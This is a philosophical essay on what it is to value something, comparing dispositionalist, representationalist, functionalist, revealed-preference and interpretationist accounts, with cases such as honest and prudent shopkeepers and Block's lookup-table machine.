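Schwitzgebel says that Juliet "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful. He thinks that once we have described her dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about what she really thinks. If he is right, a questionnaire that made her tick "yes" or "no" would have no correct answer.

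Whether Juliet values racial equality is a separate question. Her discomfort with her own reactions and her efforts to correct them are what we would expect from someone who does. A person's attitudes can be much more mixed in how she sees people than in what she cares about.

### What a dispositionalist can say about Barak

Barak, the depressed man who says that he still values his partnership with Abby, is a harder case because he keeps so few of the relevant dispositions. Jahn and Beck describe his decline in stages. At first he forgets some of Abby's needs but still talks their problems through with her. If valuing is a stored mental state, he very probably still values the partnership at that point, since his remaining dispositions and his own word are both evidence that he does. If valuing is a set of dispositions, it is unclear whether he does, because dispositionalists can disagree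 about how many he needs and how strong they must be. Once he has lost nearly all of them, he can still value the partnership only on the stored-state account.

A dispositionalist could accept that Barak has stopped valuing the partnership. His sincere words would then be what Schwitzgebel calls a wraith of an attitude, a thought that feels sincere but is accompanied by too few dispositions. Someone who is worried and tells himself that everything will be fine may be in the same position. This answer fits the idea that valuing a marriage is a way of living. But it implies that if Barak recovers, he will start valuing the partnership again, whereas most people would say that he had valued it throughout.

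The alternative is to excuse Barak. Schwitzgebel holds that a missing reaction doesn't count against an attitude if the person has blacked out or a gunman is threatening him. He considers how wide a range of circumstances the failure covers and how much they matter, and he doubts that any exact rule could replace judgement. Barak's failures cover most of his life with Abby, which counts against excusing him. But depression tends to dull people's responses to almost everything, so his coldness towards Abby is weak evidence that his attitude to her in particular has changed. If the coldness has lasted a month, his illness seems to be hiding a value he still holds, but that would be much harder to say after ten years.

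It also matters whether Barak's old concern for Abby would come back if the depression lifted. If it would, without any new reason to care about her, the excuse seems a good one. Jahn and Beck anticipate this kind of reply and suggest a variant in which Barak isn't clinically depressed but life has worn him down. The excuse is weaker there, and "kind of" may be the best answer. Barak's own word doesn't settle the matter even if values are stored states, since he may be reporting what he remembers caring about.

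### Whether dispositions explain anything

Saying that an accountant corrected an invoice because she is disposed to correct invoices explains very little. Saying that she values honesty explains more, because it connects the correction with her other dispositions, such as owning up to mistakes and feeling ashamed of a lie. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) accept that such descriptions have some use. Knowing that a man is conscientious helps us understand why he has no credit card debt and predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. They object that calling him conscientious doesn't identify the mechanism that causes him to wash up.

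A dispositionalist can answer that every disposition has a causal basis, and that this basis does the causing. Schwitzgebel is willing to identify a belief with its basis, provided the basis always comes with the right dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this fails whether the basis is a brain state or a psychological one. If it is a brain state, they argue, it will vary too much to explain why people with the same belief behave in similar ways. If it is psychological, the only plausible candidates are mental representations, which are internal states that stand for things, and accepting those would concede the argument.

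The first half of the dilemma is not decisive, because glass and porcelain have different structures, and each structure still explains why the thing that has it breaks. The second half is more serious, because an explanation of how a value leads to plans and inferences will probably have to mention how the person represents the situation. Owens (2014) tries to avoid the dilemma by arguing that we can causally explain someone's behaviour by citing a disposition, without picking out any inner state. But this abandons the critics' demand for a mechanism.

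### The case for stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are representationalists. They think that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, and they expect other attitudes to work similarly. In an old card-sorting experiment they use as an example, people who had to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups were looking for the same cards. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the second group was slower because it had to translate "spade" into a description containing two negatives. A dispositionalist can report that the second group is disposed to be slow but cannot explain why.

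They also cite a 1959 experiment in which people turned knobs, a task designed to be boring. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas lying for $1 conflicted with people's belief that they were good, and they relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Presumably this would not happen to someone who didn't mind lying. If the explanation is right, beliefs and values affect one another in ways that people do not notice and that a list of dispositions would not predict.

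Representationalists can also offer a mechanism for cases like Juliet's. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a biased egalitarian has two contradictory beliefs stored separately in her mind. She draws on one when she speaks or plans and on the other when she reacts quickly. This explains more than the answer "kind of" does, but it is a riskier claim, because it is false unless the mind has such separate stores.

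Schwitzgebel's main reply is that nobody can say which representations a person has stored. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he describes Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't have stored all of these beliefs. Representationalists therefore say that she stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. But anyone who knows the rule about adding digits can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, and it seems wrong to say they believed this before they did the sum.

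The same problem arises for values. We would say that the accountant values honesty whether she has stored "honesty matters", "never mislead a client", or a hundred narrower rules. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think reaction times could help distinguish stored beliefs from derived ones, since deriving a belief takes extra time, though they admit that reaction times alone would not be enough. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate this delay from the time it takes to understand the question.

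His argument makes it doubtful that each value we attribute to a person corresponds to one stored item. It does not show, and he does not claim, that stored items play no part in producing the pattern. The card-sorting result has a similar limit. If one shopkeeper's rule were "always give the right change" and another's were "never give the wrong change", the second might be a little slower at the till, but it would be odd to say that their values differed. A difference in representation can therefore explain a difference in behaviour without being a difference in values. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that if representations best explain the general facts about an attitude, we should take the attitude itself to be representational.

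Much of the disagreement is about whether to use the word "value" for a stored state or a disposition. Jahn and Beck think the choice depends on what we want the concept for. Psychologists looking for mechanisms have reason to prefer stored states, while people who want to know how someone will treat them have reason to prefer dispositions. Two shopkeepers alike in everything they would do, feel and think have the same values if values are dispositions, but might not if values are stored states. In 2002, Schwitzgebel was content to use both concepts of belief, and he compared asking what belief really is to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game.

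Jahn and Beck point out a complication peculiar to valuing. Suppose a woman adopts the dispositional account because she values self-examination, and the account encourages people to check how they actually live. She then finds that she hardly ever examines herself and only says that she values it. The account implies that she does not value self-examination, which was her reason for adopting the account.

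## Functionalism about values

Functionalists, like defenders of stored representations, hold that someone who values honesty is in an inner state that causes honest conduct. But they don't require the state to contain a sentence or to consist of anything in particular. In their view, a state counts as valuing honesty because of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states.

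### What functionalists add to behaviourism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Blanca, who wants coffee. A logical behaviourist would say that she is disposed to order coffee when somebody offers it. A functionalist would say that she is disposed to order it if she has no stronger desire to avoid coffee. Chisholm and Geach had argued that behaviourists could not get rid of such references to other mental states, and functionalists keep them. On this view, the accountant's valuing honesty is a state that produces a desire to correct an invoice when combined with the belief that it is wrong, and shame when combined with the belief that she has lied.

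Functionalists also treat the state as a real cause, so unlike behaviourists, they can explain why both shopkeepers tend to give correct change. The tendency comes from one inner state in the honest man and a different one in the prudent man.

Functionalists also disagree with Schwitzgebel on this point. He would say his molybdenum-loving aliens have values even if they were solid balsa wood, but a functionalist would want to find states inside the wood that influence one another as beliefs and desires do.

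In the 1960s Putnam modelled such states on a computer program. Each line of the program has the form "if the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ". Sᵢ is the state of the whole machine, so the machine can be in only one such state at a time, but the accountant values honesty, wants her lunch and believes the invoice is wrong all at once. Most functionalists therefore prefer a method that defines many states together and lets a person be in several at once.

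### A definition of valuing honesty, step by step

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) used a detective story to explain the Ramsey-sentence method, which Schlosser later adapted for behaviourists. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a bomb in the attic, Z received a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but they understand them because the detective has told them what each of the three did. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the guests have to conclude that X is Plum.

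Lewis thought that words for mental states work like "X". The theory that introduces them is common-sense psychology, which consists of platitudes that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. A very short theory of this kind, for a shopkeeper, might use V for valuing honesty, B for the belief that he has short-changed a customer, G for guilt and W for the desire to put things right:

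1. Punishment in childhood for saying false things tends to cause V.
2. The sight of too few coins in a customer's hand tends to cause B.
3. V and B together tend to cause G and W.
4. W tends to make him hand over the missing coins.
5. G tends to make him sleep badly, whether or not anybody else was in the shop.

Joined with "and", the five claims make one long sentence, T[V, B, G, W]. Every word in it apart from the four letters is one that we understood already, such as "coins" or "cause". The next step is to replace the letters with variables, which gives T[x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄]. Putting "there are" in front produces the Ramsey sentence:

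∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃∃x₄ T[x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄]

This says that some four states are related to one another, to coins and to lost sleep in the ways listed. Lewis added that only one set of four states may fit, just as the detective implied that there was only one set of murderers. The definition can then be read off:

V = the first of the only four states x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ such that T[x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄]

A person values honesty if and only if he is in state V. The same sentence defines B, G and W, so none of the four has to be defined beforehand. If neuroscientists found four brain states that fitted the description, it would follow logically that the first of them was valuing honesty, just as it followed that X was Plum.

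Some of the platitudes may be false. For example, guilty people may sleep well. Lewis allowed for this by requiring only that most of the platitudes hold. The terms then name whatever fits the platitudes best, as long as it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well.

The fifth claim excludes the prudent shopkeeper, whose worry would fade if he knew that nobody had seen him. It doesn't exclude the god-fearing shopkeeper, who sleeps badly even when nobody saw him. To exclude him, we could add that V tends to persist when a person stops believing that anyone punishes lies. We would add this because we already think that a man who is honest only out of fear doesn't value honesty. The method therefore turns our understanding of a value into a non-circular definition, but it can't improve on that understanding.

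### The same value in different materials

The definition does not restrict what V is made of. It might be a pattern of connections among neurons in the honest shopkeeper, and the pressure in a system of tubes in a Martian grocer. If both states have the right causes and effects, both creatures value honesty. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and say that the neurons and the tubes each realise the role.

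Functionalists disagree about whether the two grocers have the same value. Role functionalists say that valuing honesty is the property of having some state that plays the role. The man and the Martian share that property, so they have the same value however differently they are built. Realiser functionalists say that valuing honesty is the state that plays the role. That state is different in the man and the Martian, so strictly speaking they have different values, although both still have the property of being in a state that plays the role. Lewis took the realiser view in 1972, and remarked in a footnote that different states might occupy the same role in different species, or even in different people.

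It would be odd to say that two honest people have different values because their neurons differ, and many functionalists prefer the role view for this kind of reason. But the realiser view makes it easier to see how values cause anything. If a pattern of neural firing is enough to make the shopkeeper reach for the coins, the fact that he has some state that plays the role seems to contribute nothing further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common reply is that causation is a matter of dependence, and the shopkeeper wouldn't have reached for the coins if he hadn't valued honesty.

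Role functionalists have a second difficulty, similar to the behaviourist's difficulty with Brad's jealousy. If valuing honesty just is having a state that makes people return money, we learn little from hearing that someone returned money because he values honesty. Some philosophers answer that a value also has effects outside its definition. For example, we would learn something new if psychologists found that valuing honesty makes people unusually easy to deceive.

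The honest shopkeeper and the prudent shopkeeper have different values on either view, because their inner states play different roles. Whether we identify values with the role or with its realiser matters only for agents whose states play the same role.

The injured accountant is a harder case, because her state no longer leads her to correct invoices. Lewis later handled such cases by defining roles in terms of what is typical in a population. On this view, she still values honesty if she is in the state that typically makes human beings behave honestly. Elliott argues in *Of Mice and Madmen* that this leaves the values of individuals almost completely open. Suppose state A typically plays the role of valuing honesty, but the prudent shopkeeper is in a different state, B. Define A* as the state that is A in everybody else and B in him. One exception among billions of people makes no noticeable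 difference to what is typical, so A* fits the role as well as A does. But if valuing honesty is A*, the prudent shopkeeper values honesty. Elliott considers this a fault in the details of Lewis's theory, not a reason to give up functionalism. An obvious repair is to favour natural states like A over artificial ones like A*.

### Block's conversation machine

A functionalist who requires the right inner states has to say that a system without them lacks a mind, however well it behaves. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves well but seems to lack these states. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Perfect pretenders are not a problem for this view, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent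 without being intelligent.

Block asks us to consider the very large but finite set of conversations that two people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which the second party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape for a machine to search. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can do this for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

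A complete tape of conversations could never physically exist. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are offering an account of what intelligence is, and one possible exception refutes it.

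Block accepted that a mind need not work like ours. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then found that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. In his view, the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple. He added that it would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. So two systems can share all their behavioural dispositions and capacities even if only one has a mind.

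### A machine that looks up the honest act

Block extended the argument from typed conversation to behaviour in general. A creature's senses can distinguish only a finite number of patterns, so in a finite time it can receive only finitely many sequences of them. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a response to each. A robot using this list would behave as a person would in every possible situation.

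Suppose they do this for the honest shopkeeper. For every sequence of sights and sounds he could encounter in his working life, they record what he would do. In one entry, a customer who is leaving town overpays when nobody else is around, and the stored response is to run after him. In another, a friend asks whether his poems are any good. The robot takes over the till and never cheats anyone. If Block is right about conversation, then it seems the robot doesn't value honesty, any more than a book of the shopkeeper's decisions would.

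The robot also fails the definition built from V, B, G and W, because it has no state that combines with a belief about short-changing to produce a desire to put things right. In the honest man, one state contributes to thousands of different acts, and losing it would put them all at risk. The robot has a separate entry for each response, so a programmer could make it keep one particular stranger's money on one particular Tuesday without changing anything else.

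Moreover, a prudent man who is convinced that every fraud comes to light might do exactly what the honest man does in every situation. If so, the programmers would produce the same table whichever man they copied. The robot could hardly have both the honest man's value and the prudent man's.

The robot apparently has no values, so this case supports only the claim that behaving as if one valued honesty, even in every possible situation, isn't enough for valuing it. It doesn't settle whether two agents who both have values could match in all their behaviour and still care about different things. The cautious man would be an example of this only if such a man is really possible.

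Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argued that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine reveals its lack of intelligence, so the example supports a form of behaviourism and shows nothing about inner processes. He cited Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. To extend this reply to the robot at the till, one would have to find something in its conduct that an honest man's conduct would lack. That will be difficult if the table covers every situation, since its entries were copied from an honest man.

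McDermott (2013) gives a different reply in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He thinks people are misled because they look at the trivial program that searches the table and ignore the enormous table itself. Suppose scientists had a computer model of a human mind, and most of us were willing to say it had thoughts. Programmers often apply automatic rules that make a program faster without changing its results. Applied thoroughly enough, such rules could turn the model into a lookup table without anyone having to invent the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant the optimised version whatever mental states we grant the original, so we can't dismiss out of hand the idea that the table is intelligent.

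This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a lookup table must be mindless because looking things up is easy. But it depends on optimisation preserving a program's mental states as well as its results, which a functionalist who cares about inner roles has reason to doubt. If the model had a separate state of valuing honesty that combined with its beliefs, turning the model into a table replaced that state with a list of the actions it would have led to.

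### Whether the wiring counts

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar (2026) defends input–output functionalism, on which a system has the same mind as you if its outputs depend on its inputs as your brain's do. A brain's inputs are the states of the neurons that receive signals from the body, and its outputs are the states of the neurons that send signals to the body. Unlike most functionalists, Pelczar thinks that the wiring in between doesn't matter, at least for beliefs, desires and intelligence.

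Pelczar's version of the robot has a human body and, in place of a brain, a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets. At each moment the computer finds the incoming pattern in the first column of the open sheet, sends out the signal beside it in the second, and opens the sheet numbered in the third. With only one sheet, it would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that this brain is static, because somebody wrote all its responses in advance, whereas a person's earlier thoughts help to cause later ones. Pelczar answers that the robot's past affects its future by determining which sheet is open. Pelczar adds that you would still have a mind if a demon had written down every possible response of your brain before you were born.

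Pelczar's main argument is that our beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of them, and that the brain's input–output properties are primarily responsible for that behaviour. For values, the first claim is plausible but the second is less so, because the honest shopkeeper's concern for his customers seems to explain why his brain sends his hand towards the coins whenever he sees too few. Pelczar anticipates this objection and replies that anyone who makes it has to show why the workings that underlie the input–output properties are necessary for a mind.

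The shopkeeper who gives correct change because he fears God may provide a reason to consider an agent's internal wiring as well as its inputs and outputs. Input–output functionalists can usually tell him apart from an honest man because their theory covers long sequences of inputs. For example, a persuasive atheist might talk him out of his faith, and he would then start to cheat. But suppose that no possible experience could shake his faith, and that he has learned to say whatever an honest man would say. Input–output functionalism then implies that he values honesty. It is more natural to say that he still gives correct change out of fear, which is part of his internal wiring.

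Another of Pelczar's cases favours the other side. In it, some part of the brain is in one state when a person holds a certain belief and in another when he holds the opposite belief. A surgeon switches the state and simultaneously rewires the connections so that the switch affects nothing else. Pelczar denies that the person's belief has changed. The same seems true of values. If surgeons put a part of the honest man's brain into the state it has in prudent people, but rewired it so that he still felt guilty towards strangers and never thought of witnesses, he would surely still value honesty. A role functionalist can agree, since the new state plays the old role. So a change in wiring matters when it changes how a person's motives work, not merely because the wiring is different.

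### How much of the role has to match

The claim that states with the same role are the same value is more or less plausible depending on how much the role includes. If the role includes only inputs and outputs, the unshakeable believer values honesty. If it includes every effect that a detailed scientific psychology could describe, hardly any two people share a value. A shopkeeper's state would have a different role merely because following a rule worded with "never" caused a slight delay. Functionalists define each state through its relations to others, so two accountants whose guilt worked slightly differently would also differ in the value that produces the guilt.

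Lewis's answer, that a state need only come close to filling the role, is sensible, but it leaves open which departures from the role matter. For values, a reasonable test is whether a difference affects what the agent would still care about if his other beliefs changed. Suppose one man would stop caring about honesty if he learned that his mother had never minded his lies, and another man would not. That difference belongs in the role, but differences in how fast they do arithmetic or how they word their rules do not. This test comes from what people ordinarily mean by caring about something, not from functionalism.

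Feelings raise a similar question. Block imagined the population of China passing messages by satellite to copy the organisation of a single brain, and he doubted that the system would feel anything. If it copied the honest shopkeeper's brain, it would have a state that played the role of guilt but might not feel guilt. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replied to such objections that someone who talks about how pain feels is only talking about pain and parts of its role. Pelczar holds that a creature with no experiences could still have beliefs and desires, and could like tofu. The objection therefore matters for values only if valuing requires felt guilt or concern, in which case even a perfect match of roles might not be enough for valuing.

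Roles may also fail to determine which of two values a person has. Elliott calls this "role indeterminacy", where two different sets of mental states have the same combined role. If we changed the beliefs we attribute to a person, we could also change the desires we attribute to him so that the new set would lead to the same behaviour. A functionalist then has to add a further condition, as Lewis did when he ruled out beliefs and desires with very unnatural contents, or accept that there is no fact about which of the two things the person values.

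## Revealed preference and interpretation

Many economists avoid questions about inner roles by using an agent's choices to determine its preferences. Some infer these "revealed preferences" from choices, while others define them by choices. Interpretationists in philosophy look for the beliefs and values that together make the best sense of everything an agent does. They hold that having those values is nothing more than fitting that interpretation.

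### The weak axiom

Paul Samuelson began the revealed preference programme in economics in 1938. Economists at the time explained what people bought by its utility to them, which nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson wanted to derive the same laws of demand from restrictions on observable choices.

His main restriction is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose basket A holds four loaves and two cheeses, and basket B holds two loaves and three cheeses. When a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, each basket costs £8, and a shopper buys A. She could have had B for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for A. The axiom then forbids her to buy B whenever she can afford A. If bread rises to £2 and cheese falls to £1, A costs £10 and B costs £7, so she may buy B with the £7 in her purse. But if bread is £1 and cheese £3, A costs £10 and B costs £11, and buying B would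 break the rule. In general, if she buys basket a at prices p and a different basket b at prices q, then:

if p·a ≥ p·b, then q·a > q·b.

Here p·a is the cost of basket a at prices p.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give a version of Samuelson's axiom for choices from menus. If someone picks x from a menu, he must still pick x when other options are removed. They note that a person's choices obey this rule exactly when he always picks the highest available option in some fixed ranking. Later economists strengthened Samuelson's axiom and showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up providing the tools to derive it.

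A consistent ranking may still have little to do with what the chooser cares about. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man whose happiness we can measure and who always picks what will make him least happy, because of some mental fault or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of his own. One might doubt that a man could go on like this for long without regretting it or trying to stop. In their more ordinary case, a man receives two candidates' files, ignores their contents and picks the one on top, and an observer concludes that he prefers that candidate.

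Some preferences never show in a choice, such as a preference for spring over autumn. The accountant who wants her dead father to have been an honest man has such a preference.

### What the chooser thinks the options are

The economist Amartya Sen argued that we cannot tell what a choice reveals until we know what the menu means to the chooser. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses his example of a dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest politely takes the medium one. When the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. At home he would take the biggest. His choices break the rule for menus, so no ranking of apples fits them. They are still rational, because he wants to avoid taking the largest apple on offer, and which apple that is depends on what else is in the bowl.

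A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you in for tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you may well go home.

An economist can make the guest's choices consistent by describing his options more finely, for instance as "a medium apple when a larger one is there". But Dietrich and List point out that several explanations then fit his choices equally well. He may care about politeness itself, like the honest shopkeeper, or he may want the other guests to approve of him, like the prudent one.

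The philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection to revealed preference focuses on belief. Clarke illustrates it in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* with the example of Eve, who would rather hear Aerosmith than Beyoncé. She walks into a café where Beyoncé is playing, not knowing that another café is playing Aerosmith. If choosing an outcome just means moving one's body so that it happens, Eve has chosen Beyoncé, and a model in which she prefers Aerosmith is false. We can avoid this result by counting only what Eve does intentionally, knowing the outcome. But then the behaviour that reveals her preference already includes her intentions and knowledge.

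People can also make the same choice with different beliefs and preferences. Beck quotes an example from Francesco Guala, another philosopher of economics, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and is sorry there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. Tony's regret, which is not a choice, is good evidence of the difference between them.

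### Mindless economics and its critics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a radical version of revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. According to Dietrich and List, they hold that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. In a passage quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they argue that a new theory based on psychological or neural evidence adds nothing unless it predicts new behaviour, in which case economists can test it by observing choices.

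Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states. They answer that a theory can describe things well beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up to support theories about how people lived. The available evidence can also change, as it did when physicists learned to detect particles that were once only theoretical. Two explanations of the polite guest's behaviour might predict the same choices of apple but different answers if he were asked why he made them.

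They also argue directly that preferences are real. Scientists normally accept that something is real if their best theories cannot be true without it, unless they have reason to doubt the theories themselves. The best theories of economic choice all contain something that plays the part of preferences, so if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that preferences are real. The argument is weakest in assuming that economists have no reason to doubt their theories. Experiments in which people reverse their preferences give economists some reason to think that their standard theory is a useful approximation and not a description of anyone's mind.

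Beck notes that revealed preference theorists are usually behaviourists only about "preference" as a technical term. An economist can define a preference as a pattern of choices in her work and still mean a state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine. So even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, we would need a separate argument to show that a person's values are patterns in their choices.

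Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) takes a more moderate position. She accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe a person's options correctly. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. On her view, we should describe him as choosing avocado, and we can still treat his preference as a pattern in his choices. According to Beck, Thoma proposes that the description of an option must fit the agent's beliefs and include any perceived feature that would affect the choice.

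Beck objects that the features which make a difference are the ones the agent cares about, so Thoma has reintroduced preferences under another name. It is not clear that she has, because we could discover that the presence of a larger apple changes what the guest takes without learning whether he is moved by politeness or by a wish for approval. But this reply saves her account of preference by leaving motives out of it, and motives are what distinguish the two shopkeepers.

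In *Reply to Hausman* (Thoma, 2023), Thoma recommends ascribing preferences only to capture choices, and then asking which mental states best explain the pattern. She expects the explanation to involve attitudes to particular aspects of the options. For example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to cover coffee and tea on mornings with and without meetings, but the woman may never have thought about those combinations. She cares about the taste and about staying calm. If Thoma is right, a person's values are part of what explains her revealed preferences, and are not the same thing as those preferences.

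### Clarke's dilemma

Clarke treats mentalists such as Dietrich and List as functionalists about preferences, and argues that their position is unstable. In Clarke's model, Eve assigns a utility of 100 to hearing Aerosmith and 80 to hearing Beyoncé, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A bet that gives her Beyoncé on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise has an expected utility of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse bet has an expected utility of 85. The model therefore predicts that she will rank Aerosmith for certain first, then the two bets in that order, and Beyoncé for certain last.

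A behaviourist treats Eve's utilities and probabilities as shorthand for her preference ranking. A functionalist adds that she has inner states that play the roles of these utilities and probabilities. For instance, if she had grown up among Beyoncé fans, the state that plays the role of her utility for Beyoncé would have had a higher value, and she would have chosen differently.

Clarke shows that this may add little. Suppose we know only what Eve would choose in every circumstance. Circumstances can affect her choices only through her brain, so each one must put her brain into some state that leads to her choice. We can collect all the brain states that arise in circumstances where the functionalist says her utility for Aerosmith is 100, and call that collection "utility 100". If we do the same for every other utility level, we have inner states that link circumstances to choices just as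 the functionalist said. The functionalist's only further claim is that these collections are genuine variables, rather than artificial categories like "red solid or blue liquid".

If functionalists let any collection of states count, their view becomes merely a claim about Eve's dispositions to choose. Otherwise, they have to say which collections are genuine. They might require all the states in a collection to occur in the same part of the brain. But Eve's utilities may be spread throughout her brain, and functionalists had hoped to avoid such risky claims about the brain.

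Clarke presents this as the outline of an argument and expects it to have problems when one variable acts at several stages. Valuing honesty may be such a case, because it affects a person's guilt and plans as well as his choices. We also have less reason to fear a commitment about inner organisation if we are interested in values rather than markets. The honest shopkeeper seemed to differ from a robot with a lookup table because a single state lay behind his thousands of fair dealings. A functionalist about values should be willing to claim that such a state exists, and can do so without saying where in the brain it is.

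A milder restriction is that a variable is genuine only if something could, in principle, change its value. Clarke finds this attractive but thinks it has an odd consequence. If a voter's utilities are genuine variables, there must be some way of altering her brain so that she ranks a centrist first, then a neo-Nazi, then a Stalinist, and a social democrat last. Clarke doubts that anyone's choices are so malleable. The alteration might have to be so drastic that we could doubt whether she was still the same voter.

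### The best interpretation of an agent

Hausman objected that we cannot infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing its beliefs. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett accepted that beliefs and desires have to be worked out together, and thought an outside observer could do this.

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) asks how we could understand a speaker whose language we don't know. If he says the same sentence whenever it rains, we can guess that it means "It is raining", but only if we assume that he usually notices the weather and speaks sincerely. Davidson called this the principle of charity. An interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, or his words and actions could be evidence of anything. In later work, Davidson extended the method to desires by starting from which sentences a person would prefer to be true. He held that a fully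 informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs.

Dennett's method, which he called the intentional stance, also applies to animals and machines. We treat the animal or machine as a rational agent and work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. On this view, an agent values honesty if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes valuing honesty.

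Interpretationists can easily explain the behaviour of Sen's guest. It would be uncharitable to call him irrational, so they credit him with good manners. But two interpretations can be equally good. The prudent shopkeeper's sales fit the hypothesis that he values honesty and has ordinary beliefs about getting caught, but they fit equally well with the hypothesis that he values his reputation and believes that every fraud comes to light. Usually we could decide between the two by watching him for longer or asking him questions. If both still fitted everything he could ever do or say, an interpretationist would have to choose between several replies.

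Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that two interpretations might differ substantially without any deeper fact making one of them the true one. Davidson compared such differences to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperature on different scales. Davidson's comparison fits some cases well. Dietrich and List mention that an economist can rescale a person's utility function without changing what it implies about choice, and few economists think that only one scale is correct. But "he cares about honesty" and "he cares about his reputation" don't look like two scales for one quantity, because they attribute different desires to him.

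An interpretationist could also use the principle of charity to choose between the interpretations. Not every fraud comes to light, so the more charitable interpretation is that the shopkeeper has ordinary beliefs and is honest. This seems wrong if he really is obsessed with being found out, as some people are. Facts about his private thoughts would help, but using them means interpreting more than his behaviour.

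Davidson himself gave a reason to look beyond behaviour. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. He argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act. The prudent shopkeeper may think honesty is good and so have that reason to give the right change. If only concern for his reputation causes him to give it, an interpretation on which he acts out of honesty is false, even though it makes sense of what he does.

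### Inferring a value and then explaining with it

Critics accuse revealed preference theorists of circular reasoning. When someone chooses the vegetarian dish, these theorists infer that he prefers it, and then explain the choice by the preference. Beck argues that if the preference is nothing but the choice, they are saying that he chose it because he chose it. A speaker in the online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* makes a similar complaint about values. People say that an agent did X because it has "an X-shaped value", and forget that they inferred the value only from what the agent did.

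We can legitimately infer a cause from its effect and then use it to explain that effect. A detective infers from footprints that somebody crossed the lawn, and the crossing explains the footprints. The explanation is informative because a person who crossed the lawn may have left other traces. Likewise, an agent's valuing honesty can explain an honest act, as long as "values honesty" is not just a label for that one act.

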